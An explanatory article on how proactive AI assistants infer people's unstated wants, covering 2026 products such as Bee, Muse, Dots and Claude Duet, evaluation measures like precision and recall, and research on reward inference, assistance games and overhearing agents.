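# How a personal assistant infers unstated desires, and how anticipated preferences differ from expressed ones

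## What it means to infer a desire nobody has stated

A personal assistant is a program that handles everyday tasks for one person, such as mail, appointments and purchases. Most such programs wait for a request. A *proactive assistant* can offer help or act without one, so it has to infer *unstated desires*, which are things the person wants but has not asked the assistant for. It infers them from evidence such as speech within range of a microphone, messages, calendar entries and past choices. Meta and OpenAI both introduced proactive assistants in September 2026, and Anthropic opened a preview of one in October.

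In *AI devices that see, listen and record* (July 2026), the CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco described wearing such devices for several months. One was Amazon's Bee Pioneer, a wristband with a microphone that listens to conversation and offers advice. During a board-game night with friends, she mentioned that she would be moving to a new apartment in the autumn. The next time she opened the Bee app, it showed a reminder to book movers for October, which she found useful. The app also interpreted her words as a sign that the move was triggering anxiety about "stability" and her "sense of home", and suggested photographing "one beloved corner" of her current place to take along. Eadicicco writes that she was not anxious about the move and had not meant to convey anxiety to anyone.

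Both suggestions came from the same remark, but they use it differently. The movers reminder follows from a fact she had stated. People who change apartments have furniture to transport, commonly hire movers to do it, and need to book them ahead. Any of these links could fail. She might have had a friend with a van, and if she said only "the fall", October was a guess. But the links are all generalisations about moving house, and none concerns her state of mind. Anyone could also check whether she had movers for October.

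To call Eadicicco anxious, the system had to guess at a feeling. Many people find moving stressful, so a remark about a move makes anxiety slightly more likely. But to conclude that she in particular was anxious, the system needed evidence in how she spoke, and a passing remark over a board game offers very little. The app attributed its conclusion to her words, and it is unclear from her account whether the sound of her voice also counted. The photograph idea depended entirely on the anxiety, so it failed too. The only real check on such a guess is the person's own report, which can be mistaken but is much better evidence than a sentence overheard at a party.

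Amazon told Eadicicco that Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when they draw on limited context, and that users can mark an insight as inaccurate. The limited context explains why the guess was weak, but only partly explains why the app displayed a weak guess about someone's feelings. Bee is deliberately designed to read moods. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* describes a "daily insights" feature that highlights trends in the wearer's mood and shifts in their relationships.

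### What assistants of late 2026 take in

*Ambient context* is whatever an assistant picks up without anyone addressing it, such as nearby speech, screen content, location and time. Bee gathers it mainly by microphone. According to Bee's *Your personal wearable AI*, the system processes conversation audio immediately and then deletes it, and a paid subscription adds access to the wearer's mail and calendar. This access lets Bee act on what it overhears. Amazon says that when a wearer mentions needing to send an email or schedule a meeting, Bee can draft the email or create the invitation.

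Siri Recap, which Apple has announced for its newest watches with a beta due later in 2026, also listens through the day, at times and places the wearer chooses, but it keeps much less. Apple says that the phone condenses the transcript to less than half its length before sending it to Apple's servers for summary, and that this step removes filler words and "content suggestive of conversation tone" while preserving the topics. The summaries do not label speakers. Apple presents the feature as a memory aid and does not promise unprompted advice. In the Bee case, such a record would probably keep the fact of an autumn move but lose much of what a program could use to guess at anxiety. Both devices also pick up the speech of bystanders who never chose to use them.

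The other large group of assistants works from accounts that the user connects. Meta's assistant, Muse, connects to Instagram and Facebook to learn more about its user, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details that a person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The user decides whether Muse may only read mail or also send it.

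OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, can draw on email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and iCloud and on files in Google Drive, according to ANI's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. The company promises help "before you ask", and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives everyday examples. A dot detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill. It also finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

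Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Duet, which Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list as a research preview from 21 October. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* explains that Duet needs access to apps such as email and calendar for context and sends a brief each morning. In Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Anthropic says Duet checks the connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance faster. Claude gets screen content separately, through a feature Anthropic has offered some subscribers since March 2026 that lets Claude use their computer, opening files and clicking through what is on the screen. The person using that feature has usually set the task already, and the screen helps Claude carry out a request more than guess at one.

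Like the movers reminder, nearly all of these examples start from a recorded fact (a bill, a price, a friend's allergy) and infer a need that most people would have, given that fact. Companies pick examples that come out well, and a launch announcement is unlikely to report how many suggestions nobody wanted.

### Four kinds of preference

When we call the movers reminder right and the anxiety reading wrong, we are judging them by Eadicicco's own account. We could use other standards, and people use the word "preference" for all of them. In an invented example, Dana's train arrives at 9:15 on a Friday evening, and we need to work out what she wants for dinner.

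- An *expressed preference* is what the person tells the assistant in a request, a setting or an answer. Economists say "stated preference". Months ago Dana set her assistant to suggest home cooking on Fridays.
- A *revealed preference* is one that an observer reads off from the choices a person has made. On eight of the last ten Fridays Dana ordered pizza.
- An *anticipated preference* is the assistant's prediction of what the person would want, made before the person says so. Dana's assistant has her train ticket and the pizzeria's closing time, and it predicts that tonight she will want a ready meal from the shop in the station.
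- A *reflective preference* is what the person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. On a quiet Sunday, with her diary and her bank statement in front of her, Dana would decide that Fridays are for eating with her father, who lives ten minutes from the station and always cooks too much.

There is some case for each of the four dinners. Three of the preferences are Dana's, although only the setting is recorded in her own words. The fourth, the anticipated preference, is the assistant's prediction of what she wants, so it can be wrong.

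A forecast also needs a target, which might be what Dana would say if the assistant asked her, what she would pick from a menu, or what she would approve of on Sunday. If its designers trained the assistant on which suggestions people accept, it will tend to predict acceptance, but what Dana accepts when she is hungry at a quarter past nine may be a poor guide to what she would approve of on Sunday. Two assistants with different targets could each predict Dana's response well and still recommend different restaurants.

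Here, "anticipated" always refers to the assistant's forecast of a person's preferences. Psychologists often use the word for a person's forecast of their own feelings, such as how happy a new car will make them.

### From observation to reaction

To get from a remark at a game night to a message in an app, the assistant observes, infers, stores, and decides, and it then learns from the reaction. Distinguishing these steps is useful because each tends to fail in its own way, and fixing one may not help with another.

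Observing means turning sound, text or clicks into a record the program can use. The typical error is a misheard word or the right words credited to the wrong person. Apple warns that Siri Recap may omit, misunderstand or wrongly summarise important details. Leaving out speaker labels protects the people nearby, but a note about a move in October may then not show whether the wearer or the friend across the table is moving.

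The assistant infers a desire from the record. Its typical error is to conclude more than the evidence supports, and the anxiety reading is a clear example. An assistant can also infer too little, but that error is much harder to notice, because when the assistant misses a need, it sends no message that anyone could complain about.

Some of these conclusions go into a *user model*, the assistant's stored and revisable beliefs about one person. Stored beliefs become outdated. A reminder to book movers, for example, is useless after the move. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warns that Pulse, an earlier feature that offered ChatGPT users unprompted suggestions, may give people tips for a project they have already completed. People can correct an outdated belief more easily if they can see it. At the end of September 2026, users of Dots could not view or edit individual memories, according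 to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, and disconnecting an app did not erase what a dot had already saved from it. A full reset erased that information, along with the dot's conversations and scheduled tasks. Meta says that people can tell Muse to "forget" specific things, and since August Anthropic has listed Claude's memories by topic so that users can edit or delete each one.

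Next the assistant decides whether to act, to ask or to stay silent. It can err by offering help the person doesn't want (a *false alarm*) or by withholding help the person does want (a *missed need*). People remember Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip of the 1990s, for its false alarms. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported that Anthropic has acknowledged Duet can misjudge urgency. In its launch statement, carried by Engadget, Anthropic said it was still testing Duet's judgement about when to send a message. OpenAI limits the damage by restricting what a dot may do unprompted. Search Engine Journal explains that, in its unprompted research, a dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. A mistaken inference is therefore less likely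 to lead directly to a mistaken email, but the dot may still save it in a note and draw on it later.

Last, the assistant learns from how the person responds to the suggestion. Much of this evidence is *implicit feedback*. The person accepts, dismisses or ignores a suggestion, and the system infers whether they wanted it. The typical error is misreading the response. If Eadicicco had swiped away the movers reminder, she might have found it useless, or she might have already booked movers. Explicit feedback is clearer but can also mislead. Bee lets wearers mark an insight as inaccurate, and a wearer who marks a correct one because it felt intrusive teaches the system that the insight was wrong.

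Errors also carry forward from one step to the next. If observing, inferring, storing and deciding each succeed nine times in ten, and their failures are independent, all four succeed only about 66 times in a hundred (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough illustration of how a system with fairly reliable parts can still produce a fair number of odd suggestions.

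### Counting hits and misses

Researchers who test proactive assistants mostly report a few standard measures, all calculated from one small table. The counts below are invented. Over a month, an assistant had 200 chances to offer help, and afterwards the user marked the ones where she had wanted help.

| | She wanted help | She did not want help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant offered help | 30 | 20 | 50 |
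| Assistant stayed silent | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Precision* is the share of offers that she wanted, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of her needs that the assistant met with an offer, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because an assistant that makes more offers will meet more needs but also interrupt her more often with offers she doesn't want.

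*F1* combines them into a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is hard to inflate because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An assistant that offered help at all 200 moments would have 100% recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average of those is 60%, while F1 is 33%. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but someone who hates interruptions would trade some recall for precision.

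The *false-alarm rate* is the share of moments without a need at which the assistant spoke up: 20 of 160, or 12.5%. In some evaluations of proactive assistants, the same term means the share of offers that were unwanted, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. Both figures describe the same month, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing results.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 moments that the assistant handled correctly, is 85% here. That is only slightly better than the 80% an assistant would score if it never spoke.

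Precision also depends heavily on how often needs arise. If recall stays at 75% and the false-alarm rate at 12.5%, but only 10 of the 200 moments hold a real need, precision drops from 60% to about 24%. The assistant is still as good at telling whether a need is present, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm. This is a particular problem for wearable microphones, which pick up hours of talk in which nobody needs anything.

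All of these numbers depend on who fills in the columns, and by what standard. Suppose Dana's assistant suggests the ready meal and she buys it. The suggestion was a hit if we judge by her choice, but a false alarm if we judge by her setting for home cooking, and probably also if we judge by what she would say on Sunday. Measuring recall also requires a list of the needs she never voiced, which somebody has to draw up by asking her afterwards, having other people annotate her day, or inventing the day in a simulation. From Eadicicco's game night, we know that she wanted one of Bee's suggestions and not the other, but we can't count the needs that Bee missed.

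## How a choice becomes evidence of what someone wants

Dana ordered pizza on eight of the last ten Fridays. To learn from that record, an assistant needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they choose, one that allows for people sometimes choosing badly. Robotics researchers have worked out such a rule, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrating a task to hitting an off switch.

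The formula treats any action as a choice among options. The *choice set* contains the options an observer assumes the person had. The *grounding function* maps each option to the outcome it leads to, since people often choose things that have no value in themselves. Someone who tells a cleaning robot to avoid the rug cares about where the robot drives, not about the sentence. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more. The observer doesn't know the person's reward function, so each candidate function is a hypothesis about what the person wants.

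The last ingredient is *noisily rational choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality. This is the assumption that people pick better options more often, but not always:

P(choice, given the reward function) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options in the choice set

Here exp(x) means e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is large. The observer then updates by Bayes' rule, so the new belief in each hypothesis is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis.

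Two arguments lead to the exponential form, and they imply different explanations for an odd choice. Jeon and colleagues start from a person who settles for good enough. If an observer knows only how far the person falls short of the best option on average, this formula is the one that assumes nothing further. An odd choice is then a lapse. Economists derived the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields. In the economists' models, the person always picks the best option but acts on circumstances that the observer can't see, so the choices only look random, and an odd one has a reason that the observer missed. Both explanations give the same probabilities, but when Dana skips her usual train, an assistant should perhaps remind her if it was a lapse and leave her alone if she had a reason.

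Once someone specifies the choice set and the grounding, the formula fits quite different behaviour:

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates how to carry a cup | Every way they could have carried it | That movement itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
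| Switches a machine off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The machine stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Leaves shoes lined up by the door | Every state the hall could be in | The histories that could have ended in that state |

Switching a machine off is informative because the person could have let it carry on. The observer learns that the person preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do, and can apply that next time. Requests work the same way. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one. The observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, if the observations are independent once we fix what the person wants.

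### Two trains

Suppose Dana can take an early train to work or a later, cheaper one. Her assistant considers two hypotheses. If she values arriving early, the early train has a reward of 2 and the later train 0. If she values saving money, the early train has a reward of 0 and the later train 1. The assistant starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and sets β to 1.

She takes the early train. Someone who values arriving early would do that with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and someone who values saving money with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The belief that she values arriving early therefore rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. Each early trip multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so three trips bring them to about 35 to 1, a belief of 0.97. If she then takes the late train once, the belief drops to 0.85. The late trip counts for more than any single early trip because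 someone who values arriving early loses 2 points by taking the wrong train, while someone who values saving money loses only 1. The formula therefore gives the first person a lower probability of taking the wrong train.

The result depends on β, which somebody has to choose. With β at 0.5, one early trip gives a belief of 0.66, and with β at 3 it gives 0.95. Choices alone cannot determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix one value for everything, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies people comparing pairs of answers from a language model. The paper proposes varying β instead, so that less trustworthy choices count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, which represents how closely the person attends to that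 feature. If Dana's employer pays for her ticket and she never looks at the fare, her trips are weak evidence of how she feels about money.

Inferring what someone wants is also harder when she is new to the route and may not yet know which train suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that, when a person is still learning, an observer can in general work out only which action they prefer in each situation. The observer can't tell how the other options compare without a further assumption, such as that the person is noisily rational throughout. But that assumption fits a learner poorly, because the formula requires people to know the exact value of every option.

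The example also has only two hypotheses, but Dana might take the early train because it is quiet. If we add that as a third hypothesis with the same rewards as arriving early, three early trips leave the assistant with a belief of 0.49 in quiet, 0.49 in arriving early, and 0.01 in saving money. More mornings like these will never show whether Dana cares about quiet or arriving early, but a morning when the early train is packed might.

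### Options the person never had

If the late train was sold out all three times, the early train was Dana's only option. Both hypotheses then give it a probability of 1, so the belief stays at 0.5. An assistant that sees only Dana's ticket purchases can't tell that the late trains were sold out, and it would still reach 0.97 if it assumed they had seats. Allowing for the possibility that they didn't reduces this error. If the assistant gives each late train an independent 50% chance of having sold out, three early trips raise its belief only to about 0.77, the same as one early trip when both trains certainly had seats.

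Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashily packaged bag of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, giving the robot a wrong idea of the person's options. Often the error did no harm, because the robot's best plan stayed the same. When the person would have made the same choice from the real options as from those the robot assumed, errors in opposite directions cancelled out on average. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly believed the person's best option was available, and the person also had options the robot did not know about. In extreme cases the robot came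 to believe the opposite of the truth. The sold-out train meets the first of these conditions if Dana wants to save money.

A road map shows nearly every route a driver could have taken. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. A personal assistant rarely has such a complete list of options for dinners or evenings out. If Dana had pizza on eight Fridays but the pizzeria is the only kitchen near the station open after nine, those choices mainly reflect opening hours and are weak evidence that Dana prefers pizza.

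### Reading a room

Lined-up shoes are evidence that someone chose to arrange them, even if nobody saw it happen. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned this idea into a method. In its example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

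Their method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each hypothesis about what Alice wants, it simulates what a noisily rational Alice might have done over some number of earlier steps. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the room as the robot finds it:

P(room as found, given Alice's wants) = sum of P(past, given Alice's wants) over every past that ends in this room

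The method adjusts the hypothesis until this probability is as high as possible. The robot then plans with a weighted sum of the inferred wants and its explicit instructions. Shah and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds.

| Test | What the robot finds | What the method infers | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | An intact vase | Alice dislikes broken vases | Walks around it |
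| Toy train | A moving train and a vase, both intact | She dislikes broken trains and vases, and doesn't care where the train is | Avoids both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket near some trees | She likes apples in baskets | Picks apples without any instruction |
| Batteries | A running train and one missing battery | She wants the train to run, and dislikes batteries | Puts the last battery in the train |
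| Far-away vase | An intact vase that Alice never had to pass | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks it |

The method was compared with simpler forms of caution, such as a penalty for changing anything. That penalty protected the vase but failed with the toy train. The train kept moving, so the robot immediately broke it to keep it in one place. The robot also picked no apples, because picking one changes the room.

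The method fails the last test because none of the pasts it considered would have put the vase at risk. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that led past the vase, and this time it left the vase intact. The same logic applies to a calendar. If Dana has no meetings before ten, she may be protecting her mornings. But if all her colleagues start work at ten, nobody has tried to book an earlier slot, so the gap is not evidence of what she wants.

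Some of the inferences were wrong even where the robot behaved well. Alice doesn't dislike batteries, but using one up to run the train looks almost the same as using it up to get rid of it. The inferences also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes she had a hundred steps to pick apples and she picked two, it infers that she doesn't much care for them. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot full knowledge of how its world works and a hand-made list of relevant features, neither of which a real assistant has. They were also unsure whether a robot should take on a task it has only inferred, since it might do that instead of the task Alice set.

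### Assistance games

In the methods so far, an observer watches and then draws a conclusion. An *assistance game* puts the observer to work alongside the person. It is a formal model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one goal that only the person knows. The model specifies the possible states of the environment, the actions open to each player, the possible goals θ, and a reward R that depends on the state, both actions and θ. The two players try to maximise

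J = expected sum, over time steps t, of γ^(t−1) × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person's strategy can depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on what it has seen so far, so it has to infer θ from the person's actions. It gains nothing by merely appearing helpful, because the reward depends on the true goal. It does gain from resolving its uncertainty when that leads to better help, including by asking.

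For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of this game, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, so the assistant has to work out the design by watching the person build. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

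PPO, a standard learning method, did badly. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly puts blocks in the wrong place and loses points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from game-playing programs uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. With a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant contributed about 27% of the house, compared with about 7% for the best PPO version, and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

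Training also requires a stand-in for the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Six drew on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. The other two only pursued reward, and one of those approximated the noisily rational formula. These two predicted real players poorly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best stand-ins combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. This is fairly direct evidence that the noisily rational formula alone can be too crude a model of people for an assistant that has to work with them.

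In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the human expert 4.0 on average (±0.5), AssistanceZero 3.1 (±0.4) and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 (±0.3), with margins at the 90% level. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when it had built something wrong and they broke a block or two, it removed the other wrong blocks itself.

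The study shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal just by watching, well enough for people to notice the help. The gap between the two AI assistants is harder to interpret, because the weaker one had recordings of only nine sessions with a human helper to imitate. The setting also made inference easier than it would be for Dana's Friday dinner, for which even Dana has no fixed plan. Each participant had one fixed goal, drawn out in front of them, and every block was either right or wrong.

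### What theory can now guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round the person acts on a want, which may differ from the last round's, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both receive the same reward. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this setting. In the long run, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall from that level shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree on a code beforehand. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held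 conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. It covers a pair of methods, one of which the person has to follow. The assistant must learn the actual reward after every round. The person's wants may change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose suggestions gradually shape its user's taste.

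Other work asks how an assistant should interpret a single action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Partway through, a block at the side suits both shapes, while a block on top suits only the second. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and always chooses well. Someone who wants the first shape would then certainly place the block at the side, and someone who wants the second would do so half the time. If the robot's earlier belief in the first shape was b, its new belief is

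b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

Starting from 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.4. The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape, and the person could have done nothing at that point to stop it. Assuming a higher β doesn't help because the calculation already assumes the person chooses perfectly.

A robot that expects the person to choose actions partly to inform it can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. Anyone who wanted the second shape would have made the unambiguous move and put the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the person's goal in one step and leads to the best possible joint play.

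The approach works because the person knows that the robot is watching and acts accordingly. But someone who buys a train ticket usually isn't trying to signal anything to an assistant, and Eadicicco was not signalling to her wristband when she mentioned her move over a board game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the approach helps even if the person isn't trying to communicate, because it makes the robot more responsive to what the person does. That seems right for a shared building task, but if an assistant listens all day, making it more responsive to cues that nobody meant to give could easily make things worse.

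### Wants and mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how people turn wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer can never derive this assumption from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both components from it.

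Applied to Dana's pizza Fridays, their argument allows at least three explanations:

- She wants pizza and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid pizza and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference, and orders pizza by a fixed habit that ignores her wants altogether.

All three predict the same orders. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More data can't help, since the proof assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This problem is deeper than the one in the quiet early train example, where observing a different morning could have distinguished between the hypotheses.

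Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation. Most people would dismiss it as absurd, and simplicity is the natural reason to give. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. A realistic account of a person also has to specify many particular biases and how strong each one is, which makes it longer than any of the three explanations above. They support this last claim with only a qualitative argument and present it as a conjecture.

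An assistant can predict that Dana will choose pizza again without deciding whether she wants it or keeps giving in to it. Her past choices may predict this more accurately than her own settings do. But if the assistant tries to help her do better than she does by herself, it has to decide which of her habits to support and which to treat as errors.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier result that the noisily rational formula reliably recovers the best course of action only for people who take the best action more often than any other. If Dana would rather eat at her father's but has pizza instead on eight Fridays out of ten, an assistant using the formula will infer that she prefers pizza, and more Fridays like these will only make it more confident. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*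 (2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An assistant could start from a small set of such assumptions and learn the rest from data. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of these assumptions already, although nobody has listed which ones.

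This reply is promising if the assumptions only have to be roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof needs a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under some conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model improves the inference. The main condition is that choices respond steadily to rewards. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must not push them towards vanilla. In their experiments, which included a lunar-landing game and data from real players, small errors in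 the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. However, they assumed from the start that the data point to a single reward function, so their results show that rough assumptions can be good enough, but not where those assumptions should come from.

Knowing what kind of mistake someone makes helps a great deal in inferring what they want, even without knowing the mistake's exact size. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people, some of them short-sighted. Treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational led to very poor inferences, while assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness often worked much better. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers from a person's behaviour how their memory fails. An assistant with such a model could recognise that someone who orders coffee twice in a week may have forgotten the first order, whereas the plain formula would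 infer that they have come to like coffee more.

Psychology can supply more of these models, though none is complete. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a study of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. A neural network trained on all the data predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory, and a mixture of classic theories did as well as the network with far less data. Choosing between gambles with stated odds is much simpler than choosing how to spend a Friday evening, so it is unclear how well these results apply to everyday choices.

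Another option is to use evidence besides behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one, so it learns the connection directly, without a theory of human error. The system came close to the best achievable score on an existing test of inference from flawed behaviour and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks. However, new behaviour has to resemble the training examples, and somebody has to provide the pairs for a personal assistant. That probably means asking people what they wanted.

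But an answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it as much as to a pizza order. They point out that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If Dana says she would rather eat with her father, her assistant learns something about what she wants only by assuming that people's answers usually reflect what they want. We rely on that assumption in nearly every conversation, and it still allows for Dana being wrong about herself.

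## What overheard conversation and social signals can and cannot show

When Dana tells her assistant that she would rather eat with her father, she means the assistant to hear it. But a device that listens all day mostly picks up things people say to each other. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys programs that work from such talk, which it calls *overhearing agents*. A chatbot's user speaks to it directly, and it can ask when a request is unclear, but an overhearing agent has to infer what the user intends without asking. Before it can treat a remark as evidence of a want, it has to work out who is speaking, to whom, about whom, and whether the speaker is expressing a want at all.

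The survey classifies these agents along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| When the agent is active | Always; when the user presses a button; after the conversation, from a recording; or when a rule applies, such as entering a meeting room |
| What it takes in | Audio, text or video |
| Where suggestions appear | On a screen, a wearable or a smart-home device |
| What it can change | Nothing, as when it looks up a calendar; or something, as when it adds an appointment |
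| How soon help must come | At once, or at any later time |
| Who sees the result | The user, as a suggestion; or nobody, as when the agent updates its own notes |

The first two dimensions largely determine how good the evidence is. An always-active agent misses no opportunity to help, but it gets no clear signal that the user wants help, whereas a button press is strong evidence that they do. Zhu and Callison-Burch report that user-started agents were activated a fifth as often as always-active ones. User-started agents probably miss more opportunities to help, because people can't always tell when help would be useful. An agent that works after the conversation, as Bee does for its daily summaries, can use all of the conversation but can't help while it is happening.

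Most of the systems in the survey transcribe speech and give a language model only the text. This loses most of the pauses, hesitations and changes of tone that might show that someone is unsure.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

*BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can tell speakers from listeners, using 9,498 utterances from recorded meetings and from conversations filmed through a participant's glasses. The model named the right speaker 54% of the time from still images and a transcript. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers used several microphones to find the direction of the voice and marked it on the image.

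Working out whom the speaker was addressing was harder. Accuracy stayed at around 50 to 60% with every method tested, and the transcript alone did as well as the transcript with images. The main difficulty was telling whether a remark was for one person or the whole group. In the meetings, even human-labelled gaze, wording and the order of turns distinguished the two only 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the speaker was known to be addressing one person, a simple rule picked the right person 79% of the time.

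A live assistant also has less information than one that works from a finished recording. Given the whole recording, a standard program missed, falsely detected or misattributed 18.8% of the speech time in meetings. A different program, built for live use, had an error rate of 26.5% when it could wait five seconds before deciding, and about 31% when it could wait only half a second.

People also find the task difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) had 12 people watch recorded meetings, pausing after each utterance to say whom the speaker was addressing. Their answers matched the reference labels 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The viewers were not native speakers of English, which may have lowered their score. The labels are also uncertain, because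 the trained annotators who produced them agreed only moderately.

In the same study, Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 38.3% without the earlier conversation, but only to 59.6% without sound and video. An automatic transcript with about a quarter of the words wrong did just as well. A device that starts listening in the middle of a conversation may therefore lose more accuracy than one that mishears some of the words.

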